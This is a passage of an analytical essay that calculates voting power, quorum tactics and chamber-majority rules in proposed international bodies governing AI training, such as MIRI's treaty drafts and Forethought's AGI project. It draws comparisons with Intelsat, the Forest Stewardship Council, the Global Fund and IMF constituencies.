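Average loyalty is a poor guide to these results, although it was a good one on the nine-seat board. When average loyalty is 0.95, the chance that all ten elected members vote yes can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.50 if one sceptical government defects half the time and the other nine never do, and 0.95 if all ten defect together on one proposal in twenty. When the average is 0.9, the chance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. To judge whether the elected members could pass an exception, a designer would need to know how loyal the most reluctant member is, which is hard to infer from the average.

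A loyalty of 0.9 is also a high estimate for this group. The treaty distributes the elected seats by "equitable geographic representation", so the ten members would come from different regions and have no obvious reason to vote together. Their loyalty would also be hard to measure, because half of the elected seats come up for election every year and any particular ten members would have a short voting record.

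### Breaking the quorum

The Council's quorum is two-thirds of its 15 members, or ten. Any six members could therefore prevent it from deciding anything, including matters that need only a majority, by staying away. The five permanent members could do this with one elected ally.

A boycott can therefore block a measure more effectively than a no vote. Suppose the ten elected members want a challenge inspection, which takes eight votes, and the five permanent members oppose it. If the permanent members attend and vote no, the inspection passes with probability 0.99 at a loyalty of 0.95 and 0.93 at 0.9. If they stay away, and any elected member who disagrees with the bloc's line stays away too, the Council has a quorum only when all ten elected members attend. The inspection then needs the support of all ten instead of eight, and its chances fall to 0.60 and 0.35, the same as for an exception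 opposed by all five permanent members.

The tactic depends on elected members who oppose the inspection staying away instead of voting no. If two of them attend and vote no, they complete the quorum and the inspection passes eight to two. The tactic also depends on the five permanent members acting together. If one of them attends, two elected members must be absent to break the quorum.

A boycott could backfire by making an exception easier to pass if "two-thirds" meant two-thirds of the votes cast. An exception would need ten yes votes if all 15 members voted, but only seven if just the ten elected members attended. At a loyalty of 0.9, the elected members would reach seven 99% of the time, as long as their dissenters attended. The draft's wording, "two thirds majority vote of the Executive Council", favours counting all 15 seats but does not rule out the other reading.

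The draft has a separate procedure for changing the technical limits, such as the FLOP thresholds. The Council first seeks consensus. If it has none after 24 hours, it votes, and a majority of members "present and voting" is enough to accept the change. One objector can therefore delay a change by a day but cannot stop it.

In UN rules of procedure, members who abstain are present but not voting. If the phrase has the same meaning here, very few yes votes may be enough:

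| Members present | Abstaining | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

So three governments out of 15 could confirm a new worldwide limit on AI training if two voted against it, five abstained and five stayed away. This is an extreme case, and governments that cared about the limit would presumably turn up and vote. But under another clause of Article III, decisions not listed separately "require a majority", and Article XIV refers to "a majority vote from the Executive Council" for changes of this kind. If these clauses override the more specific one and mean a majority of all members, a new limit always needs at least eight votes.

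Such a clause would be hard to correct after the treaty took effect, because changing voting procedures requires an amendment, which fails if any member state rejects it.

### Powers that need no vote

The Director-General has no seat on the Council but could matter more than any member. The draft allows exceptions for activities that the Director-General deems safe, but does not make clear whether this condition applies to every exception or only to those outside the listed fields. If it applies to every exception, the rule amounts to a vote among 16 voters in which the Director-General has a veto. If the Director-General is as likely to approve as to refuse, the Director-General's Banzhaf measure equals the chance that at least ten Council members vote yes, which is 0.151. Each Council member's measure halves to 0.061, because a member's vote now matters only when the Director-General approves.

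An index can include this veto because it affects the result of a vote, but not the Director-General's emergency power. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that the treaty covers or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the Council's approval to continue. During those 30 days, no Council member's vote can affect the change, whatever the voting rule.

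How much this matters depends on whether the Council can undo the effects. A lower threshold might stop a training run for a month, and the run could resume if the Council let the change lapse. A higher threshold could have permanent effects, because a developer could start and finish a run above the normal limit before the Council voted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, 1,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. Raising the threshold would be hard to justify because emergency changes require a security risk, but the draft does not limit the emergency power to tightening the rules. It also does not expressly stop the Director-General from reissuing a change when it expires.

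The Director-General also controls much of the Council's agenda. The Secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards "by means of the Director-General", and the Council approves or rejects them. If nobody else may propose such changes, a Director-General who likes the current thresholds can keep them by proposing nothing, even when all 15 members want a change. The Council could respond by recalling the Director-General, but that takes ten votes, so six members can block a recall that the other nine want.

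Most training runs would never come before the Council. Countries may conduct runs below 10²² FLOP freely and must report those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency beforehand. A run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline without limit. It can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The draft gives these powers to the agency without naming an organ, but the Secretariat's staff would presumably exercise them, so an official who decides to request more time would have more influence over an ordinary run than a government with a Council seat.

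Individual governments also have powers outside the Council. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or military force. The Council reviews the action afterwards. A country with strong cyber and military forces therefore has more influence than its single vote gives it. Any country may also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, and losing a leading AI power would do more damage than losing most elected members.

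### A council of two

MIRI's own draft, published in November 2025, shares much of its text with the first one but distributes power very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. All "proactive" decisions need consensus. Each member can also veto the decisions of a technical body, which replaces the first draft's Secretariat. The Council may invite other countries to join the debate, but they cannot vote.

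Each of the two governments is decisive when the other votes yes, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, and every other country has zero. This council has no blocs, and disagreements within either government affect the outcome only if they change how that government votes.

The table compares who could block the same decisions under the two drafts.

| Decision | Fifteen-member council | United States and China |
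|---|---|---|
| Exception to the training ban | Six members, or the Director-General | Either country, or the Director-General |
| Challenge inspection | Eight members by not voting yes, or six by staying away | Either country |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Half of those voting, or six by staying away | Either country |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's staff | Inspectors from either country |

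The last row shows the biggest change for AI developers. The first draft treats the agency's silence as approval, while the later one requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing, wherever in the world it takes place. Because the clause names those two countries rather than the Council's members, a country that joined the Council later would gain a veto over general policy but not over individual runs, unless the parties also changed that clause.

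Consensus also lets either country block a challenge inspection of its own territory, whereas in the first draft a Council member under suspicion has only one vote in 15. (Under both drafts, the inspected country must approve the inspectors, but only from a list drawn up in advance.) Scher and colleagues partly make up for this veto by having both countries run their own verification programmes, using their intelligence services, and by giving both all of the technical body's information. Their agreement therefore relies less on the Council's votes to detect cheating than the first draft does.

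MIRI's *Summary* says that the Council might never grow beyond the two founders. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power might join, but they want to limit how many states must consent so that the agreement stays flexible. Calculations support such a limit. Under consensus, each member of a council of n has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which halves with each added member and is 1/16 for a council of five. If each government favours a proposal with probability 0.9, it passes 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 21% with 15. On the first draft's Council, where 10 of 15 votes are enough, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

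A power index gives the same result for the Council's own decisions and the technical body's decisions, because one government can stop a change under either rule. The rules differ when a government doesn't respond. Suppose each government fails to respond 10% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to support or oppose a change. A Council decision, which needs two yes votes, passes 20% of the time, while a decision of the technical body, which stands unless a government vetoes it, survives 30% of the time. The technical body's rule favours whoever acts first, as does the Director-General's emergency power, which this draft keeps.

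### Voting by investment

The research organisation Forethought has proposed that countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The author expects many of the details to be wrong and includes them to make the idea easier to criticise.

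Countries would vote in proportion to their equity in the project. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning mainly those that do not train very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would have voting rights.

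Most decisions take a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. On those decisions it has a Banzhaf measure of 1 and everyone else has zero, even if the others all vote together. The author accepts this because the United States would probably not join on weaker terms.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and what limits to set on the values it learns. The list omits approval of a member's own training run, which the draft treaty requires above 10²⁷ FLOP. It also omits changes to that threshold, though it may cover them as treaty amendments. If the list is complete, the United States alone could decide whether another member may train a large model. It would still have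 to follow the project's policy on safe development, which needs a supermajority.

The project takes its name, "Intelsat for AGI", and much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules that Intelsat adopted in 1964. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was never to fall below 50.5%. (The report says that new members could take at most 17% of the votes and that founders' shares would shrink in proportion. That would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%, so the starting share was probably closer to 61%, or a separate guarantee protected the minimum.)

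Important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. After 60 days without agreement, the extra votes required for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites fell to 8.5%. The European countries negotiated the agreement as a bloc. If they had also voted as one, the members' Banzhaf measures would have been as follows.

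| | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| European bloc | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan, each | 0 | 0.0625 |

The delay took away Europe's veto but left it with most of its power, because the three other countries could replace Europe only by acting unanimously. In the first 60 days, European countries with 4% of the votes could also have joined Canada, Australia and Japan to reach 12.5% and pass a decision against the rest of Europe. It is hard to tell from the record how often such splits occurred, since most decisions were unanimous.

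COMSAT, an American company that the US government had set up, also had a form of agenda power in Intelsat. It managed the satellite system and had already contracted for the first satellite before the other countries signed the agreement. A calculation based on voting shares would leave out that choice. The American position weakened from 1973, when new agreements capped the US share at 40% and moved management to Intelsat itself.

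### Which shares count?

Forethought does not say whether two-thirds of the votes means two-thirds of all the equity or two-thirds of the equity that carries a vote. The smaller founders' power over major decisions depends on which is meant. The calculations below assume that the eight smaller founders have equal shares, or 1.875% each.

If all the equity counts but only the nine founders vote, the other 33% has the effect of a no vote. The founders have 67% together, barely above the 66.7% they need, so losing any one of them defeats a proposal. The United States therefore has the same Banzhaf measure as New Zealand, 1/256 or 0.004, despite having 28 times as many votes. If the United States votes yes and the line for each of the other eight is to vote yes, the proposal passes with probability 0.66 at a loyalty of 0.95 and 0.43 at a loyalty of 0.9. The founder test doesn't change the result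 here, since the proposal already needs all nine founders.

This result depends on the founders having equal shares. They can spare a third of a percentage point. If each founder invested in proportion to the size of its economy, New Zealand's share could be smaller than that, and it would then have no power to block a major decision. Forethought also limits the board of governors to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so a founder with such a small share might not get a seat.

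If the count excludes shares without a vote, the result is almost the opposite. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%. The United States then holds 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. It can do this whenever the count excludes at least 22 points of equity. The founder test is then the only check on the United States, which needs five of the eight other founders. Blocking a proposal now takes refusals from four of those eight, which happens about once in 200 votes at a loyalty of 0.9.

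The order in which the project sells its shares could have the same effect. If unsold equity does not count, the United States would pass the two-thirds test alone before any of the 23% was sold. It could lose that position later if other countries bought enough shares. Some of the most important decisions, such as which company should develop the AI, would probably come early.

Countries could also buy the 23%. Forethought encourages China to join and sets no limit on one country's purchases. Suppose China bought the full 23%, all equity counted, and the countries in good standing did not vote with their 10%. The United States and China would together have 75%, and a proposal that China opposed could pass only if all nine founders supported it. China's Banzhaf measure would be 0.180, almost the same as the United States' 0.184, although China would have less than half as many votes and would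 not be a founder.

| How major decisions are counted | United States | Each other founder | Chance of passing if the United States votes yes and the others have a yes line at a loyalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity counts, only founders vote | 0.004 | 0.004 | 43% |
| All equity counts, China votes with 23% | 0.184 | 0.070 | 71% |
| The 23% leaves the count | 0.363 | 0.137 | 99.5% |
| The 23% leaves the count, no founder test | 1 | 0 | 100% |

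(The percentages treat the founders' loyalty as independent, and the second row assumes that China is equally likely to vote either way.)

The case in the last row could arise in practice, because Forethought's main text includes the founder test but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. If negotiators used the appendix and removed the companies' shares from the count, the United States would control major decisions as well as ordinary ones. The proposal aims for "meaningful constraints on US power" in major decisions, so the omission is probably unintentional. Intelsat's rule avoided this uncertainty by requiring a fixed 12.5% on top of the American votes, which had to come from other members.

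The founders may also vote in blocs. A reader commenting on a copy of the proposal that Forethought posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the Five Eyes would have 67% of the votes and could pass major decisions against everyone else. However, 67% is the total for all nine founders. With equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%. Even if they had enough votes, they would still need a sixth founder to pass a major decision.

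If the companies' shares are not counted and the Five Eyes always vote together, they need only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If those four vote independently, at least one agrees with the bloc 94% of the time. The bloc's measure of voting power is 0.938, and each of the four has 0.063. If one ally of the United States defects from the bloc, the rest need two of the four, and get them 69% of the time. The four chip-making countries could block every major decision by staying united, but if one defected, a united Five Eyes would have enough votes.

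### Checks outside the ballot

Forethought's proposal would restrain the United States with kill switches as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, so the US government could try to seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. The leaders of all the founding countries would therefore have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each leader can use the switch alone, any founder could shut the project down, even over matters that the United States could decide alone in a vote. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed part of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

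The project would also encrypt its models' weights, if technically feasible, and give each of the nine founders part of the key. Any six founders could unlock the weights, regardless of their equity. Each founder is therefore decisive when exactly five of the other eight agree, which gives each a Banzhaf measure of 0.219. The United States, with 52% of the votes, would have no more power over the key than New Zealand, and six other founders could unlock the weights without its consent. The encryption restrains the United States only while it has no other usable copy of the model, and dividing the key cannot guarantee that.

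## How do chambers and thresholds change what defectors can do?

Under the founders' test in Forethought's plan, a major decision depends on who votes yes as well as how many do. A board with *chambers* does something similar by counting each group's votes separately, which changes how much a defector can achieve.

Suppose each of the three blocs on the nine-seat board takes a position, and each member votes with their bloc with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two blocs want to approve a training run and the third opposes it. If every member voted with their bloc, the run would get six votes and pass with a quota of either 5 or 6.

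With defectors in every bloc, the two quotas give different results. The six members with a yes line supply six yes votes with probability 0.5314, five with probability 0.3543, four with 0.0984 and three with 0.0146. The opposing bloc supplies at least one yes vote with probability 0.271 and at least two with probability 0.028. With a quota of 5, the run passes if the two favourable blocs supply five votes themselves, or if defectors from the opposing bloc make up the shortfall:

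0.5314 + 0.3543 + 0.0984 × 0.271 + 0.0146 × 0.028 = 0.913.

With a quota of 6, the same reasoning gives

0.5314 + 0.3543 × 0.271 + 0.0984 × 0.028 = 0.630.

Suppose approval instead requires *concurrent majorities*, meaning at least two yes votes in each three-member chamber. A chamber follows its line if at most one member defects, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The run passes if both favourable chambers follow their line and the opposing chamber does not, which has probability 0.972² × 0.028 = 0.026. Under a quota, one defector from the opposing bloc can be enough to pass the run, but concurrent majorities require at least two.

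This last figure depends on members defecting independently. With the same average loyalty in the opposing bloc, it could be zero if only one member ever defected, or as high as 0.14 if members always defected in pairs.

### How often the board can act

James Coleman also defined a body's *power to act* as the share of all possible divisions that pass a proposal. For the nine-seat board with a quota of 5, it is 1/2. If a proposal needs a majority in each of the three chambers, it falls to 1/8, because each chamber approves half the time under independent voting. The table compares several rules.

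| Approval requires | Two blocs for, one against, each bloc a single voter | The same, with a loyalty of 0.9 | Power to act | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes votes | Passes | 0.91 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Six yes votes | Passes | 0.63 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Seven yes votes | Fails | 0.15 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Five yes votes, with at least one from each chamber | Fails | 0.27 | 0.46 | 3 |
| A majority of every chamber | Fails | 0.03 | 0.13 | 2 |

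By Coleman's measure, a quota of 7 is slightly stricter than chamber majorities. But when one bloc opposes the other two, a proposal is about six times as likely to pass under the quota as under chamber majorities. With six loyal supporters, it needs only one defector from the opposing bloc under the quota, but two under chamber majorities.

Even when all three blocs favour a run, a rule requiring a majority in every chamber blocks it 8% of the time, because two defectors in the same chamber are enough to defeat it. Three defectors, one in each chamber, would not defeat it. Under a simple quota, it makes no difference which bloc the defectors come from.

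### Three chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Under its current statutes (FSC, 2026), each chamber has a third of the votes in the General Assembly, regardless of its size, and splits them equally between members from the global North and South. A motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the votes overall. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* confirms that abstentions count towards the quorum but not towards the result.

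On the nine-seat board, a two-thirds requirement would add nothing to the requirement for a majority in each chamber, since two votes from each chamber already make six out of nine. The two-thirds requirement does matter at FSC, because a large chamber can approve a motion with barely more than 50%. If one does, the other two chambers must average about 75% for the motion to reach two-thirds.

FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017) gives the yes vote in each chamber for 16 ballots. Applying different rules to those figures gives these results:

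| Rule | Motions that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes overall | 13 |
| Two-thirds overall | 8 |
| A majority in every chamber | 5 |
| Two-thirds overall and a majority in every chamber (FSC's rule) | 4 |

The comparison assumes that members would have voted the same way under any rule. It also covers mainly the closer contests, because the assembly used a show of cards when the outcome was clear. Of all 35 motions that went to a vote, 15 passed.

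Four motions won two-thirds of the vote overall but failed in the economic chamber. The closest to passing, on Indigenous cultural landscapes, won 78.4% overall but 47.5% in the economic chamber. It would have passed if about one in 20 of that chamber's no votes had switched to yes, or if about one in ten had become abstentions. Another motion, for FSC to do more to influence government policy, won a majority in every chamber but fell short of two-thirds overall, with 64.1%.

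The economic chamber could stop a motion without voting as a bloc. When 52.5% of it opposed the motion on Indigenous landscapes, the motion failed, just as it would have if the whole chamber had opposed it. In the 16 ballots with published figures, the economic chamber was the least united of the three. Its average Rice index was 0.30, equivalent to a 65 to 35 split, compared with 0.43 for the environmental chamber and 0.66 for the social chamber. In Mongabay's *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), Grant Rosoman, an adviser at Greenpeace International who attended the assembly, accused the economic chamber of block voting and described a "red sea" of raised no cards. He may still be right about the votes by show of cards, for which FSC published no figures.

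Similar results followed in 2022, according to *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* by Earthsight, a group that campaigns against illegal logging. A motion on tracing wood through supply chains won 74% overall but lost by 54 to 46 in the economic chamber. Earthsight also blames that chamber's veto for the defeat of a motion on FSC's internal culture, but that motion won only 52% overall and would have failed the two-thirds test anyway. By Earthsight's account, the other chambers also used their vetoes, rejecting a proposal to let FSC expel critics among its members, which 73% of the economic chamber supported.

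### Chamber tests that are easier to pass

FSC's board of directors has 12 seats, four for each chamber. When the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs seven yes votes, including at least two from each chamber. A chamber that splits two to two therefore does not by itself block a decision.

This small change greatly affects the power to act. If all 12 directors vote independently, 27% of divisions pass under the board's rule, compared with 3% if approval required three votes from each chamber and 39% if any seven votes were enough. But the change does little to help a proposal that a whole chamber opposes. With two chambers in favour, one against and a loyalty of 0.9, the proposal passes 5% of the time under the board's rule and 87% if any seven votes are enough.

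The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining outside national jurisdiction, has a Council of 36 countries. Under a 1994 agreement, decisions of substance that do not require consensus need two-thirds of the votes cast and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. Three of the chambers have four members each, so three of the 36 countries can stop a decision. If all four members of one of these chambers vote, at least two must vote yes for the decision to pass, as on FSC's board. If all four abstain, the decision fails on FSC's board but can still pass at the Seabed Authority.

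For mining applications, the 1994 agreement requires chamber majorities to reject a plan rather than to approve it. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan of work, the Council approves it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. A similar rule on the nine-seat board would let a technical panel's approval stand unless all three chambers voted to overturn it. Under independent voting, seven in eight training runs would then go ahead instead of one in eight. If two blocs opposed a run and one supported it, the run would go ahead 97% of the time at a loyalty of 0.9. Requiring a majority in every chamber makes the default outcome harder to overturn, whether that default is refusal or approval.

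The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, divides its 20 voting board members into two groups of ten. One group represents donor governments, companies and foundations, and the other represents developing countries, non-governmental organisations and communities affected by the diseases. A motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group, which is seven votes when everyone attends. Four members of one group can therefore block a motion. Blocking would take seven members if a motion needed only two-thirds of the whole board.

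Defectors have even less chance of overturning the line of a group this size. If both groups have a yes line and a loyalty of 0.9, a motion passes 97% of the time. If one group has a no line, the motion passes about once in 100,000 votes, because seven of its ten members would have to defect.

### Casting a group's votes as a unit

Chamber majorities hide some dissent, since a chamber that approves by two to one counts the same as a unanimous one. Most member countries of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) belong to constituencies, each of which elects one director to the Executive Board. That director must cast all of the constituency's votes the same way, so a country that loses the argument inside its constituency even has its votes added to the side it opposes.

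*The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (Leech, 2003) reports that one country had more than half of the votes in each of the constituencies represented by Canada, Brazil, India, Italy and Switzerland. If a constituency decided by simple majority, that country controlled all of the constituency's votes and the other, smaller members had no power.

The effect was less obvious in a constituency of eight countries led by Spain. Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua had 9,301 between them. A majority required 46,495 votes. Any two of the three large countries could reach that, but none could with only the five small countries, since even Spain would have had just 40,040. The three large countries therefore had equal power and the five small ones had none. If Mexico and Venezuela outvoted the other six, the director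 would cast all 92,989 votes their way, including the 43% that belonged to the other six.

Estonia was in the same position among the eight Nordic and Baltic countries. It had 902 votes, and a majority required 38,139. Sweden, Finland and Estonia together fell 144 votes short, and no other combination made Estonia's votes decisive. Given the 2003 voting weights and assuming a simple majority inside each constituency, these results are as certain as Luxembourg's lack of power in 1958.

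If the nine-seat board used unit voting, each group would take an internal majority vote and cast all three of its votes accordingly. This is the same composite game as the developers' caucus, but with all three groups caucusing. With two blocs in favour, one against, a loyalty of 0.9 and a quota of 5, a run would pass with probability 0.95, slightly more than the 0.91 under individual voting. Defectors matter less because their group casts their votes with its majority, so they change the result only if they win the internal vote.

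As with a single caucus, the board could approve a run that most members oppose. This happens when two groups each favour the run by two to one and the third opposes it unanimously, which occurs 4% of the time in this example. Under independent voting, unit voting reverses the simple-majority result in 54 of the 512 possible divisions, or 10.5%.

Unit voting also prevents outsiders from measuring cohesion. The board's record would show each group's three votes on the same side every time, giving a Rice index of 1, even if the group had split two to one on every application. To estimate loyalty, outsiders would need the records of the internal votes.

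### Deadlock

If members vote independently and those in each chamber are equally likely to approve or refuse, each extra chamber with a veto halves the power to act. A fourth chamber would therefore reduce the nine-seat board's figure from 1/8 to 1/16. In 2017, FSC's members voted on a proposal for a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples. It won 60% of the social chamber's votes but only 27% overall.

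The power to act, like other a priori figures, does not predict how often a real body will reach a decision. An assembly as large as FSC's would almost never reach a two-thirds majority if its members voted by tossing coins, but FSC's assembly passed 15 of 35 motions in 2017.

Negotiation accounts for some of the difference. A veto gives a proposal's supporters a reason to look for a version that every chamber can accept. Rosoman recalls that after a disastrous assembly in 1996, members learned to negotiate between chambers before a vote, which produced broad support for important motions in 1999. In 2017, members amended 28 motions at the assembly and withdrew 22. The economic chamber blocked one motion on Indigenous cultural landscapes, but the assembly passed another on the same subject by a show of cards.

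Rosoman mainly complained that the economic chamber had rejected motions without joining these negotiations. He saw its votes as a choice to leave FSC's standards unchanged and feared that environmental and social groups would lose interest. An AI board could have the same problem if it used chamber majorities for its safety rules as well as for individual training runs. Two developer members could then block any stricter rule, just as two public-interest members could block any run.

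### Capture of a small chamber

An outside interest would have to control five members of the nine-seat board to block every approval under a quota of 5, but only two members of the same chamber under chamber majorities. Securing approvals would be harder under chamber majorities, because it would take two members in each chamber, or six in total, instead of five.

FSC's structure creates a similar risk because a chamber keeps its third of the votes even if it has few members. According to an older English version of FSC's *Statutes*, each member's voting power shrinks as others join the chamber. Each member of a small chamber therefore has more weight, and fewer new members could change the majority. FSC limits individuals, as opposed to organisations, to 10% of the votes in each Northern or Southern half of a chamber. The rules for assigning members to chambers also matter, because a company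 that joined the environmental chamber could weaken that chamber's veto from inside. The current statutes require applicants to show interest and expertise in the chamber's field, and FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists a 2025 motion on the criteria for assigning new members.

Conflict-of-interest rules can make a small chamber even smaller. FSC's directors, for example, must abstain when they have a conflict of interest. If a developer on the nine-seat board had to abstain on its own application, and its chamber still needed two yes votes, both of the other developers would have to approve, so each could veto a competitor's application. With a yes line and a loyalty of 0.9, the chamber's chance of approving would fall from 97% to 81%, even if the competitors had no commercial reason to refuse. Rosoman alleges that at FSC, pulp and paper companies that already had certification tried to keep their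 rivals from getting it.

### Pressure on a known swing member

Someone who knows which member is wavering can concentrate on that member. How much this achieves depends on the voting rule and on whether the rest of the member's chamber is united.

In both of the table's situations, two blocs favour a training run and their members have a loyalty of 0.9. In the united chamber, all three members have a no line, and pressure raises one member's chance of defecting from 10% to 50%. In the divided chamber, one member is certain to vote yes and another no, so the third is the swing member.

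| Approval requires | United chamber: chance of approval before pressure | United chamber: chance of approval after pressure | Divided chamber: chance that the swing member decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes votes | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Six yes votes | 0.63 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Seven yes votes | 0.15 | 0.35 | 35% |
| Five yes votes, with at least one from each chamber | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1% |
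| A majority of every chamber | 0.03 | 0.09 | 94% |

When a chamber is united, a lobbyist has the most to gain under a rule that requires only one yes vote from each chamber, because winning over the least committed member usually decides the result. Requiring a majority in each chamber protects well against this, since a second member would also have to defect. But once the chamber is divided, the swing member decides the result almost every time under chamber majorities, even though the line for six other board members is to vote yes. With a quota of 5, the run would almost certainly pass without the swing member's vote.
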